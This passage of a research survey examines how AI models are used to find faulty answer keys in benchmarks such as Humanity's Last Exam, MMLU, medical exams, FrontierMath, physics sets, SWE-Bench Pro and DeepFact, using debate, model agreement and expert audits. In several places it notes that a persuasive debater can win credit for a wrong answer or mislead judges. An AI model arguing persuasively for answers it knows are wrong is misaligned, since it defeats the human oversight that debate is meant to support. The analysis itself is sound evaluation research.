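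The panel that ruled on these nine disputes had two judges from OpenAI's GPT family and two from Anthropic's Claude family. Each judge could vote for Theoria's answer, vote for the key, or call the question ambiguous. A side won only if at least three of the four judges voted for it both when the answers were anonymous and when their sources were labelled. Three disputes met this standard, two for Theoria's answer and one for the key. The other six counted as ambiguous.

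When the answers were anonymous, 13 of the 36 votes were for neither side. All four judges called one question ambiguous in both conditions. If Saldivar and Slivinski had ignored the votes for neither side and gone by the majority of the rest, Theoria's answer would have won five disputes instead of two. It would have won one of the five with only one vote, because the other three judges had called that question ambiguous. The maintainers would then have replaced a key that most of the panel was unwilling to reject. However, judges who had to choose a side might have voted differently.

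Zhai and colleagues gave their models a similar option. A model choosing among three proposed repairs could instead answer "EMPTY", and was instructed to do so rather than make something up. A debate over an answer key needs both verdicts, because "EMPTY" means a new answer is needed, while "ambiguous" means the wording has to change.

Labelling the sources did not consistently favour the key. On one question, a third judge switched to Theoria's answer after the labels appeared. That would have been enough to overturn the key under the labelled condition alone, but the change did not count because the same result was required twice.

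The two keys that lost may be wrong, even though experts had approved them for the Gold set. The evidence for this is weak. Theoria's checks had relied on Claude models. Two of the four judges came from the same family, and all four may make the same mistakes as those models. Also, no one defended the keys. A defender might have found a reading that made a key correct, or persuaded the judges to keep a wrong one.

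Saldivar and Slivinski also interpret their system's result too generously. They give a second, more favourable success rate that counts an answer as correct if it differs from the key in a defensible way. On this measure, all 105 certified answers are correct, including the one that their own panel rejected in favour of the key, by three votes to none without labels and four to none with them. The measure will also credit a wrong answer if the debater argues for it well.

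A different experiment in *Theoria* suggests that an opponent could help expose hidden premises, which are assumptions that an argument needs but never states. GPT-5.5 examined 95 proofs, each with one planted error. When it read a proof as a whole, it caught 19 of 20 arithmetic errors but only 20 of 32 hidden premises. When the proof was in Theoria's step-by-step form, it caught 29 of the 32 hidden premises but did no better on arithmetic. The oganesson key depends on hidden premises of this kind, such as that a noble gas need not be a gas. The challenger's job in a debate is to point them out, which may do for an ordinary argument some of what the step-by-step form did for these proofs.

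Exposing the premise won't always produce a verdict. On one of the nine questions, the four judges split evenly between Theoria's answer and the key both times, and none of them called the question ambiguous. The maintainers could reword a question that all four judges found ambiguous, but they would need an expert to settle this one.

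## MMLU and medical exams: model agreement and a reviewer who defends the key

MMLU is older and easier than Humanity's Last Exam, and its wrong keys are easier to find. Students helped collect the questions from free online sources, and questions didn't have to be ones that models got wrong. Many of the errors are copying mistakes, so the right answer can often still be found in the original textbook or website. When a dozen strong models all reject the key to a question like this, they are nearly always right. Disputes over medical exam keys are less clear-cut, and one audit of these exams assigned an AI reviewer to defend the key.

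### The expert baseline

Gema and colleagues' experts checked 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject, in a set known as MMLU-Redux. More than 9% had some fault. Adjusting for the different sizes of the subjects, the team estimated that 6.49% of the whole benchmark, or about 900 of its 14,000 questions, is faulty.

Virology was by far the worst subject, with faults in 57 of the 100 questions. About 30 had a wrong key and about 15 were unclear. Many of the wrong keys belonged to simple questions, such as how to describe a pandemic, so the most likely cause is a program that misread the textbook's answers. Three expert annotators had an agreement score of 1.0 on whether a formal logic question had a fault, but only 0.67 in virology, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Other annotators might therefore have counted somewhat more or fewer than 57 faulty questions.

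The effect on rankings is smaller than it looks. When Gema and colleagues dropped the faulty virology questions, one Llama 3.1 model rose from 16th place to joint first. But only three percentage points had separated those places, and with 43 questions left, first and fifth place differed by a single question. In human sexuality, GPT-4's score fell from 91% to 43% when only the sound questions were counted. Wrong keys can't explain that drop, because a model that gets 91 of 100 questions right can fall that far only if more than 80 of them are removed. Something else probably went wrong, perhaps in how the program read GPT-4's answers.

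### Twelve models against the key

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested how well agreement among models identifies MMLU's wrong keys. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 questions to four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer, which differed from the key.

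MMLU-Redux had already found wrong keys in 34 of the 69 cases. Yue and Vance found wrong keys in 29 of the other 35 and left six unresolved. The key was therefore wrong in all 63 resolved cases, and the models' answer was right in 61 of them. One of the two exceptions had no fully correct option, and in the other, experts chose an answer that neither the key nor the models had given.

One question is about how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. The answer key has both falling, while the models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models are right, because the purchase raises consumption and lowers net exports by the same amount. A challenger could explain this in two lines, and a judge could check it with an introductory textbook.

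EconoTimes credits Yue and Vance themselves with the 29 new findings and doesn't mention blinding. If they could see which answer the models had chosen, they were in much the same position as a judge in consultancy, with twelve models agreeing on an answer and nobody defending the key. They left six cases open, so they didn't simply defer to the models. The 34 older cases are safer evidence, because Gema and colleagues' experts had judged them two years earlier. Even if all 29 new findings are mistaken, those older cases alone put the share of wrong keys among the 69 at about half.

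Model agreement also misses many wrong keys. MMLU-Redux had corrected the keys to 85 of the 5,406 questions, and the twelve models united against only 34 of those original keys, missing 51 (60%). If the models catch 40% of all wrong keys, as they did of those 85, the 63 they caught imply a total of about 158. MMLU-Redux and the models have together found 114, which would leave about 44 undetected. The real number may well be higher, because models are probably more likely than average to miss an error that experts missed.

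Debate would have helped little with the 69 disputes. Maintainers who simply adopted the models' answer would have fixed 61 of the 63 wrong keys and, as far as anyone knows, lost no right ones, so a persuasive defender of the key could only have protected mistakes. Debate could help more with the 51 errors that unanimity missed. To find them, though, maintainers would have to contest keys that only some of the models reject, and many of those keys will be right. In the cybersecurity audit, which used a looser rule of this kind, right keys outnumbered wrong ones by almost three to one.

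### Other ways to find suspect keys

Smaller groups of models can also be used to identify disputed keys. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) describes a detector that compares three models' answers on MMStar, a multiple-choice test about images. On 134 of the 1,500 questions, every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, and it differed from the key. These questions are only candidates for correction. The models often make the same mistake, so the audit does not establish how many of the keys are wrong. The share of questions flagged roughly matches the error rate that other researchers found in MMStar with new human labels, but the two methods may have flagged different questions.

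The Stanford AI Lab's method, like Land and Bikel's check of GPQA, looks for questions on which better models do worse. Its only input is the record of which questions each model got right. The lab uses this record to compute three statistics, which measure how strongly success on a question is associated with success on the others or with a high overall score. It flags questions where the association is negative.

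Experts then checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. In the best case, they confirmed that 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty. "Faulty" includes ambiguous wording and grading errors as well as wrong keys. The three statistics flag different questions, and none finds every fault.

The lab also asked OpenAI's o1 to review the first 100 questions of GSM8K, and 98% of the questions it called faulty were faulty. But nearly all of those faults were the grading errors described earlier, so the figure is almost no evidence of how well a model judges answer keys.

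Unlike a unanimous vote, a statistical flag doesn't provide an alternative answer, so someone still has to find one for the challenger to defend.

### An audit of medical keys

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, compared twelve models from six providers on 3,076 medical questions. The questions came from MedQA (the US licensing exam), MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams), PubMedQA (yes, no or maybe questions about published studies) and MedBullets (practice cases for US exams). All twelve models missed 107 questions, and on 94 of those, at least eight models gave the same answer.

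To find out whether the keys were at fault, Nananukul and Kejriwal had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit 612 questions. These were all 107 that every model had missed, 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and, for comparison, 60 drawn at random from those that every model had answered correctly. They shuffled the three groups together and gave the auditor each question with its options and key, but not its group or any model's answer. The auditor chose its own answer before rating the key as correct, correct but no better than an alternative, ambiguous or flawed, wrong, or outdated.

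A second AI reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, then re-examined every flag. A flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key. Of the auditor's 136 flags, 125 stood.

| Questions | Audited | Flagged | Flag stood | Wrong key | Outdated key | Equally good alternative | Ambiguous or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models disagree | 445 | 68 | 60 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 39 |
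| All twelve models wrong | 107 | 68 | 65 | 18 | 1 | 22 | 24 |
| All twelve models right | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only 25 of the 125 upheld flags require changing the key's answer. The rest require new wording, a second accepted answer or removal. One MedMCQA question refers to a figure that the dataset does not include. Another offers the option "All buccal cusp are fo same size> all lingual cusp are of same size". In PubMedQA, many disputes are about whether a qualified finding amounts to "yes" or "maybe", and two debaters could argue about that at length without either making a factual mistake.

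A debate would better suit some other cases, such as a PubMedQA question about whether the Barthel index, a scale of how well patients manage daily activities, is by itself an adequate measure of outcome after a stroke. The keyed answer is "yes", but all twelve models answered "no". The defender would have to point to the sentence in the study's abstract that supports "yes", and the judge could read it.

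When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed all 125 questions, every model's accuracy rose by two to three points. The order of the twelve models stayed the same, except that DeepSeek V4 Flash moved ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro after being tied with it. Every model had missed the same 65 of the 125 questions, which lowered all the scores equally, so only removing the other 60 could change the order. Based on the published percentages, Pro had matched the key on about 28 of those 60 and Flash on about 19. Pro had therefore tied with Flash partly because it matched the key more often on questions where the key was doubtful.

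### What the defender added

The audit was much more selective than a majority vote among the twelve models would have been. Eight or more models agreed on an answer different from the key's on 94 questions, and the flag stood on 59 of them. A maintainer who relied on agreement would have changed all 94 keys, but the second reviewer's own answer matched the models' on only 45. Agreement was also a fairly weak sign of a problem, since the flag stood on six of the other 13 questions that every model missed, where the models had no common answer.

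The auditor did nearly all of this selection. On the questions every model missed, it did not challenge 39 of the 107 keys, and the defender successfully defended only three more. Where the leading models disagreed, the defender successfully defended eight. It may have had better arguments to draw on there, since some of the models had usually agreed with the key, but the numbers are too small to tell.

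The audit doesn't show whether the 11 rescued keys are correct, so the defender may have prevented false alarms or preserved errors that the auditor had caught. The audit also has no comparison with a second reviewer given neutral instructions, who might have cleared the same 11 flags simply by looking again.

In principle, the 125 concessions should be better evidence against the keys than concessions from a neutral reviewer, because this reviewer was told to defend the keys. But this holds only if it really tried. Language models can easily be persuaded by a well-written objection, so the reviewer may have conceded 92% of the time because the objections were very good or because it gave in too readily. Nananukul and Kejriwal don't name the model they used as the reviewer. If it was also Claude Opus 5.5, it was reviewing arguments that it would probably have made itself.

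The procedure also lacked most features of a debate. The defender itself decided whether the key should stand, and the auditor could not reply, unlike in the debates that other researchers have run on MMLU-Pro. However, this defender could concede when a key was plainly wrong.

No clinician has checked the 125 flags. Nananukul and Kejriwal say so, and have released the questions with both reviewers' reasons for clinicians to examine. Until clinicians do, the audit cannot give a correction rate or a false-overturn rate, because both require knowing which keys are right. It does show that two AI reviewers agreed on 125 questions, and that dropping those questions hardly affects the rankings.

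The closest the study came to a human check of the keys was in a different part, where a licensed veterinarian reviewed 50 verdicts from the model that graded free-text answers and could also mark any key that looked wrong. The veterinarian marked two keys, or 4%. The sample was small, and the grader had rejected half the answers in it, so this result can't replace a proper relabelling by doctors.

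### Errors that nobody disputes

The auditor checked 60 of the 1,448 questions that all twelve models had answered correctly and flagged none. This is reassuring, but the sample is small. Even if 5% of the 1,448 questions (about 70) were faulty, an audit of 60 would have a roughly one in twenty chance of finding none of them.

Errors that the models share could hide more wrong keys. If twelve models matched a wrong key, a thirteenth will probably accept it too, and this auditor saw the key while choosing its own answer, which made the key easier to accept. The defender saw only the keys that the auditor had flagged, so it could not catch wrong keys that the auditor had accepted.

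The audit also left out some of the questions most likely to have wrong keys. If the four leading models all chose the same answer against the key, but one weaker model chose the keyed answer, the question belonged to none of the three groups. The Stanford AI Lab uses statistics to detect roughly this pattern, in which better models do worse.

Using models from different companies gives limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of more than 350 models, found that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they had different providers and designs. In the MMStar audit, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 64 to 74% of the time, compared with about 26% when the researchers shuffled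 the questions to break any connection between the models.

These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, because the researchers count any answer that differs from the key as an error. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake. In a subject like MMLU's virology, this could account for much of the apparent correlation.

Choosing a defender from another model family may not help either. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models judged claims against a fixed set of evidence. Replacing the Qwen auditor with a model from Google's Gemma family did not make the auditor's errors more independent of the Qwen judge's. A Qwen judge and a Gemma judge were both wrong about 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

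Agreement among models is much less trustworthy on harder questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports how often the answer was wrong, according to the key, when eight candidate answers to a medical question were all the same. The share was 13.4% on MedQA and 79% on MedXpertQA, a much harder set. Some of those MedXpertQA keys may be mistaken, but surely not most. In the MMLU result, unanimous models were right in 61 of 63 cases. A maintainer who relied on that result to replace MedXpertQA keys whenever the models unanimously disagreed with them would probably replace a great many correct ones.

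*Unanimously Wrong* also tested whether outside evidence can overturn a false consensus. The researchers searched for evidence against each unanimous answer, showed it to the model and asked the question again. Across three medical benchmarks, the model abandoned 14 to 26.5% of wrong answers but only 3.3 to 5.5% of right ones. Debate depends on counterevidence being more persuasive when the answer is wrong, as it was here.

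The difference is still too small to justify changing answers automatically. With the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, 6.2% of the unanimous MedQA answers were wrong. The counter-evidence overturned 15.4% of the wrong answers and 3.7% of the right ones. For every 1,000 unanimous answers, it overturned about 10 wrong ones and 35 right ones.

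## FrontierMath and physics benchmarks: AI flags errors and experts decide

No clinician has ruled on the flags from the medical audit, but people did decide what to change after an AI-assisted review flagged errors in FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. They corrected or removed 42% of the problems, although mathematicians had reviewed every one before its release.

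### From one in twenty to 42%

More than 60 mathematicians helped make FrontierMath. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that expert reviewers checked each problem for correctness and ambiguity. The team then ordered second reviews of a random sample and found errors in about 1 problem in 20. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (Epoch AI, 2025) gave the original estimate as 7%, counting fatal ambiguities in the wording as well as faults in the key or the grading program. At the time, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and used 10% as a cautious figure.

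On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised updated scores after a thorough human review. The corrected version came out on 12 June, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists the changes.

| | Before | Corrected | Removed | After |
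|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Errors were slightly less common in Tier 4 (38%) than in the easier tiers (43%), but they were harder to repair. Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 and only 5 of the 128 in the easier tiers.

The second reviewers probably missed most of the errors in the problems they checked. If 42% of the problems were faulty and the reviewers caught every fault, they would find at most one faulty problem in a sample of 20 about three times in 10,000, so bad luck in sampling can't explain the early estimate. Part of the gap between the two figures may have other causes, since Epoch AI added problems after the first estimate and the 42% may include lesser faults. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, so a reviewer may well have followed the writer's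 solution instead of solving the problem independently.

In 2024, no model could solve more than 2% of the problems, so nearly every disagreement with an answer key was the model's mistake. Models became useful for challenging answer keys only once they could solve many of the problems themselves.

### What the errors did to scores

In January 2026, corrections to two FrontierMath Tier 4 problems changed how models scored relative to each other. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that one problem had a faulty grader and the other had a faulty statement. After the repairs, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort had both problems right, worth about four percentage points on a set of 48. GPT-5 Pro and two other settings of GPT-5.2 had only the one with the faulty grader right.

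The June revision changed far more problems, so scores from before and after it are not comparable. It also casts doubt on how Epoch AI interpreted the old scores. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled all its runs and found that models had solved 57% of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once. It guessed that repeated runs would raise this to at most 70%, allowed another 10% for problems with errors, and concluded that models probably could not solve the remaining 20% or so.

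The share of problems that no model had solved, 43%, is the same as the share of Tiers 1–3 that turned out to have errors. Many of the unsolved problems probably had errors, though the two groups can't match exactly, because models can answer some badly worded problems and some sound ones were surely too hard.

### What Epoch AI has published

In the notice and the changelog, Epoch AI doesn't name the models that did the review, describe how they looked for errors, or report how many flags the human reviewers rejected. It also doesn't mention anyone arguing for the existing keys, so the review was probably not a debate.

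The totals don't show how many of the flags were false alarms. AI flagged about a third of the 350 problems, or about 117, which is 30 fewer than the 147 that Epoch AI changed. Either the later review found more faults or the final count includes errors that were not fatal. The totals would fit if people accepted every flag and made about 30 other changes, or if they rejected 40 flags and made about 70 other changes. FrontierMath is good evidence that an AI-assisted review can find many errors that experts missed, but it gives no false-overturn rate.

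Outsiders can't repeat the review, because only 12 of the problems are public. Epoch AI has since begun to audit other organisations' benchmarks. Stewart (2026) announced the initiative in *The Epoch Brief* as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Two weeks later, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported there that one benchmark was verified, three were flawed and four had too little published information for a verdict. For FrontierMath, it would also be useful to know how many of the AI's flags the experts rejected.

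### Why a calculation is hard to argue with

Challenges work well in mathematics because the judge can often test an objection without trusting the challenger. FrontierMath already requires a model to submit its answer as a short Python program that runs within 30 seconds. A challenger could submit its objection in the same form.

Suppose the key gives N as the smallest whole number with some property. If N lacks the property, one test of N is enough to show that. If a smaller number has the property, the challenger names it and the judge tests it. The judge doesn't have to know how the challenger found the number, and the defender's arguments can't change the result. If the key is right, the defender can test every smaller number to show that none has the property, as long as there are not too many.

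Other keys are harder to test. Suppose the key gives 12 points as the size of the largest possible arrangement. If someone produces an arrangement of 13, the key is wrong. But if the true maximum is 11, the challenger has to prove that no arrangement of 12 exists. The judge can ask the defender to produce one. Failure would be suspicious but not conclusive, because an arrangement can exist without anyone knowing how to construct it.

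For a long calculation, each side can submit a program that prints its intermediate results. The judge finds the first result on which the programs differ and asks both sides to justify that step. Because the judge can rerun the step, a persuasive debater has little room to mislead there, but has more room earlier, when deciding what the program should calculate.

Several models had given the answer 281718171540 to one of FrontierMath's public problems, and Epoch AI found in January 2026 that this was the right answer to the problem as written. The problem was misstated. In a debate, the challenger could have run the calculation the wording called for, while the defender ran the one the writer intended, and both programs would have been correct. The judge could have learned from them that the wording and the key did not match, but not which to change.

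Valid counterexamples often expose only careless wording. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6.1 Sol picked out the main theorems of mathematics papers and searched for explicit counterexamples. Each counterexample was then checked and rated for severity. About 64% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026 had a counterexample. Only 6% had a major error, meaning a central claim needed reworking. Another 30% had an error that was simple to fix, and 28% had a gap in the literal statement, though the intended claim was clear.

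Fewer than one in ten of the papers with a counterexample had a major error. If benchmarks are similar, many valid counterexamples will require rewording the question rather than changing the answer key, as the complaint about GPQA's Kraus-operator question did.

The rate of major errors fell to 1.5% in 137 papers from August and September 2026. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician who worked on the experiment, thinks some authors had probably already run an AI check and fixed what it found. Gehrunger also suggests that models may have more trouble finding errors in arguments that AI helped to write. If so, checkable evidence would not remove shared errors, since a challenger has to think of the right counterexample before anyone can test it.

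Formal proof leaves less to dispute. Epoch AI uses Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, for a newer set of 68 conjectures. It is confident in any proof that passes, as long as the formal statement expresses the right problem. AI wrote 18 of the formal statements under Epoch AI's direction, and Epoch AI warns that these may contain errors. A judge would still have to compare the formal statement with the original question, but that is usually much less work than following a proof.

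### Physicists re-grade 250 rejected answers

A calculation can often settle a physics question too, but physics questions depend more on unstated assumptions. The re-grading published in September 2026 that produced 24 conflicting labels on Humanity's Last Exam also covered three other benchmarks. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, physics doctoral students examined all 250 questions on which the benchmarks' own graders had rejected GPT-5.6-Sol's answers.

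| Benchmark | Rejected answers | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 (57.2%) | 95 (38%) | 12 (4.8%) |

A benchmark error is a fault in the question or the answer key, while a grader error occurs when the grading program rejects a correct answer. PHYBench's program, for example, gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the same quantity in the form (√6/18)P.

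In a debate over one question from Humanity's Last Exam, the challenger could show in one sentence that the key is wrong. The answer is a ratio of two quantities, each of the form 1 − cos θ, and the key is −√2. A cosine is never more than 1, so neither the quantities nor their ratio can be negative. Showing that the right answer is 2 − √2 takes a little more work, but the question writer had already done the algebra correctly and made the mistake in the last line of arithmetic.

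When the model really is wrong, which is rare, a defender of the answer key could win just as quickly. On one question, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly worked out three symmetry factors, 48, 16 and 128, but gave the sum of their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the factors. It made the same error in all four attempts in a later test. A defender would only have to quote the question. On another question, in three of four attempts, the model took an extra minus sign from a paper that calculates a related but different quantity. A judge who looked up the paper would find the minus sign there and might well wrongly side with the model.

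Other disputes are about what the words mean. A UGPhysics question asks whether a particle on a spring can return to equilibrium more quickly with less than critical damping, the amount at which it settles fastest without overshooting. The answer in the key is no, and the model answered yes. The model is right if "return" means reaching equilibrium for the first time, but the writer may have meant settling there. A simulation would support either answer, depending on which of these times it measured.

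### What correction did to the physics scores

On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the physicists excluded the questions they judged faulty. Its average number of correct answers hardly changed, going from about 95 out of 202 to 91 out of 116. The higher score therefore depends almost entirely on whether the 86 excluded questions were faulty. If 20 of them were sound and the model had got them wrong, its score would be about 67%.

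The correction also moved GPT-5.6-Sol on PHYBench from last of three models, with 26.5%, to first, with 90.2%, just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of that gain probably came from replacing the grading program. But the students had reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol missed, so the team could exclude only those. If GPT-5.6-Sol matched a wrong key and another model did not, the question still counted against the other model. A fair comparison would need to contest the keys for the questions that each model missed.

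### Whether the AI's review swayed the experts

The students saw the question, the reference solution, the model's answer and a preliminary review by an AI. Two students reviewed 196 of the 250 questions, and they disagreed on 56 (28.57%), which went to a third review. Given how often each label appears in the final results, they would agree on nearly half the questions by chance. On the chance-corrected scale where MMLU's annotators scored 0.67 in virology, these students would score about 0.46.

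In 34 of the 56 disagreements, one student blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the grader, so neither thought the model was wrong. The other 22 were about whether the model had made a mistake. Because 22 is more than the 12 errors finally attributed to the model, the 4.8% figure is rather uncertain.

The AI's review may have influenced many of the students, especially on questions that would take hours to work through, though they clearly did not all copy it. If the review gave a fluent argument that the key was wrong, the student was in the position of a judge in consultancy. Two students who read the same review were also not independent, and may have agreed more often because of it. The size of the effect is unknown because no group of students worked without the review.

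The same project used a different procedure for two other benchmarks, requiring reviewers to outline their own approach before reading any reference solution. They found faults in 30 of 50 problems from CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter, and 21 of 56 from CritPt, which covers research-level physics. The students had found faults in 86 of the 202 text-only physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The questions differ too much for a close comparison, but experts can evidently find this many faults without starting from an AI's verdict.

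The physicists who reviewed CritPt did not have its official answers, so they derived new ones. Before anyone repaired a question, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% against these new keys on the 56 problems, compared with a published score of 32.3% on all 70. Reviewers could use AI tools but had to verify the results independently. As with the repaired keys in Humanity's Last Exam, errors shared by the new keys and the model's answers may account for some of the higher score.

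OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, allows a more direct comparison between AI and human reviewers. SWE-Bench Pro is a set of 731 programming tasks in which a model passes if its code satisfies hidden tests. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as possibly broken. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own judgement before seeing the AI's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. The two reviews agreed on the kind of fault in 74% of cases. They differed most over tests that check too little of the requested feature, which the engineers chose as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark and the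 agents for 4.1%.

The engineers blamed the benchmark more often than the agents did, so they were not just accepting the AI's complaints. But every task they saw had already been flagged, and if they knew that, they may have expected to find something wrong. "Not broken" was not the most common label for any of the 286 tasks. Nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same review, so the audit can't show how many faults the filter missed. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* that human annotation cannot reliably catch hidden assumptions and brittle grading in complex tasks, but at least on the tasks that OpenAI's filter flagged, people found more faults than the agents did.

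Both audits could have measured this influence with little extra work. The physicists could have withheld the AI's review until each student had recorded a verdict, then counted how many students changed their minds and in which direction. Both teams could also have included some unflagged questions, as the medical audit did with 60 questions that every model answered correctly. If reviewers found faults in many of those too, some of the faults they reported in the flagged questions would be doubtful. When experts audit AI challenges to their own labels, as they did for DeepFact, they may instead lean towards rejecting the challenges, because they have a reason to defend their labels.

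## DeepFact: experts judge challenges to their own labels

In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), specialists labeled claims and then decided whether an AI system's objections to their labels were right. They accepted most of the good objections and rejected most of the bad ones, though they still defended some of their own mistakes.

The claims are sentences from long research reports that AI systems write after searching the literature. Each label records whether published work supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it undecided. The labels serve as an answer key for AI fact-checkers. A sentence may draw on several papers, and a hard one can take hours to check.

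### How audit-then-score works

Huang and colleagues call their procedure audit-then-score. It starts with experts' labels, each with a written rationale, and then runs as follows.

1. An AI fact-checker, the challenger, gives its own verdict and rationale for every claim.
2. Where its verdict differs from the label, it proposes a revision and submits its evidence.
3. An auditor, who may be a person or another AI system, compares the new rationale with the recorded one and accepts the proposal if the new case is stronger.
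4. Accepted verdicts and rationales replace the old ones.
5. Only then do the maintainers score the challenger, using the revised labels.

In symbols, the benchmark at round t, Bₜ, is a list of entries (cᵢ, dᵢ, yᵢ, ρᵢ): a claim, the report it comes from, its label and the rationale for the label. The challenger produces a verdict ŷᵢ and a rationale ρ̂ᵢ. If Aₜ is the auditor, the accepted revisions and the new benchmark are

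ΔBₜ = {(cᵢ, dᵢ, ŷᵢ, ρ̂ᵢ) : ŷᵢ ≠ yᵢ and Aₜ(ρ̂ᵢ, ρᵢ) = ACCEPT}

Bₜ₊₁ = Bₜ ⊕ ΔBₜ

where ⊕ means that each accepted entry overwrites the old entry for the same claim.

*Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, the team's own article for general readers on Amazon Science, explains why this might work. An expert starting from scratch has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a verdict, while an auditor can concentrate on comparing two cases.

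### Hidden claims with known answers

To measure whether the labels improved, Huang and colleagues hid 143 claims with known answers among the 621 in their test set. They made 120 of these false by altering sentences from real reports. One alteration swapped two citations, crediting a 2012 paper with a 2025 finding about antibiotic resistance. Another changed a reported rate from one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. The other 23 were narrow, true claims that the team had checked against their citations.

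The specialists were PhD students who had published in the fields they checked, such as public health and control theory. They wrote the research questions that the reports answered, and they knew their full pay depended on passing a hidden test. Each took three of the 15 reports in the test set, so there were apparently only five specialists.

About a month after the last round, the specialists saw the hidden claims and how the team had made them. They confirmed all but one of the answers. The medical audit and the FrontierMath review had no such check.

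Working alone, the specialists labelled only 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (61%), although they had reported high confidence. Labelling every claim unsupported would have scored 83.9%, because only 23 claims were supported. The specialists made 56 mistakes, so they must have accepted at least 33 unsupported claims.

| Round | Challenger | Hidden claims right | Accuracy | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
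|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 87 | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 115 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 122 or 123 | 85–86% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 130 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

SmolAgents is a general-purpose agent that can search the web, and DeepFact-Eval is the team's fact-checker. The published figures for Round 2 differ by one claim. Huang and colleagues describe four rounds, but nobody challenged anything in the first round, so three rounds of challenges produced the whole rise.

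Many claims needed work in Round 1 partly because the team favoured important claims and ones that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. That checker, SmolAgents with GPT-4.1, was also the first challenger.

Some of the rise in accuracy may not have come from the challengers' evidence. The specialists rechecked the same claims over several rounds, and no comparison group did so without an AI's help. Reading hundreds of objections may also have made the specialists more suspicious. Greater suspicion alone would have raised their accuracy, because five out of six hidden claims were false. A single accuracy figure can't show whether this happened.

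### How the specialists answered the first challenger

Huang and colleagues also report what happened to each hidden claim when a specialist audited an agent. The labels that ended up correct in this breakdown add up to 80.5%, which matches Round 1's 80.4% apart from rounding, so the breakdown covers only the first challenger, SmolAgents. Its percentages convert exactly into numbers of claims.

| Specialist's first label | Challenger | Label after audit | Share | Claims |
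|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% | 4 |
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% | 16 |

Specialists changed their label in 80% of the cases where they were wrong and the challenger was right (22.4 of 28.0 percentage points), which is the correction rate (s). The challenger misled them in 17% of the cases where they were right and the challenger was wrong (2.8 of 16.1 points), which is the false-overturn rate (f).

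The estimates of s and f come from 40 and 23 claims, respectively. Even if each claim is independent, s could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%, and f from about 7% to 37%. Having only two possible labels also raises the correction rate. Huang and colleagues count "contradictory" and "inconclusive" together as unsupported, so changing a wrong label always produces the right one. With numerical answers, a change can replace one wrong answer with another.

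Of the 63 challenges to hidden claims, 40 were right and the specialists accepted 36, so any bias towards their own labels was small. They judged 51 of the 63 correctly, compared with 40 if they had accepted every challenge and 23 if they had rejected every one. The labels after the audit were also more accurate than the challenger, which was right about 72.7% of the hidden claims, so the specialists did more than defer to it. However, about 63% of the contested labels here were wrong, and the share may be far lower on an ordinary benchmark.

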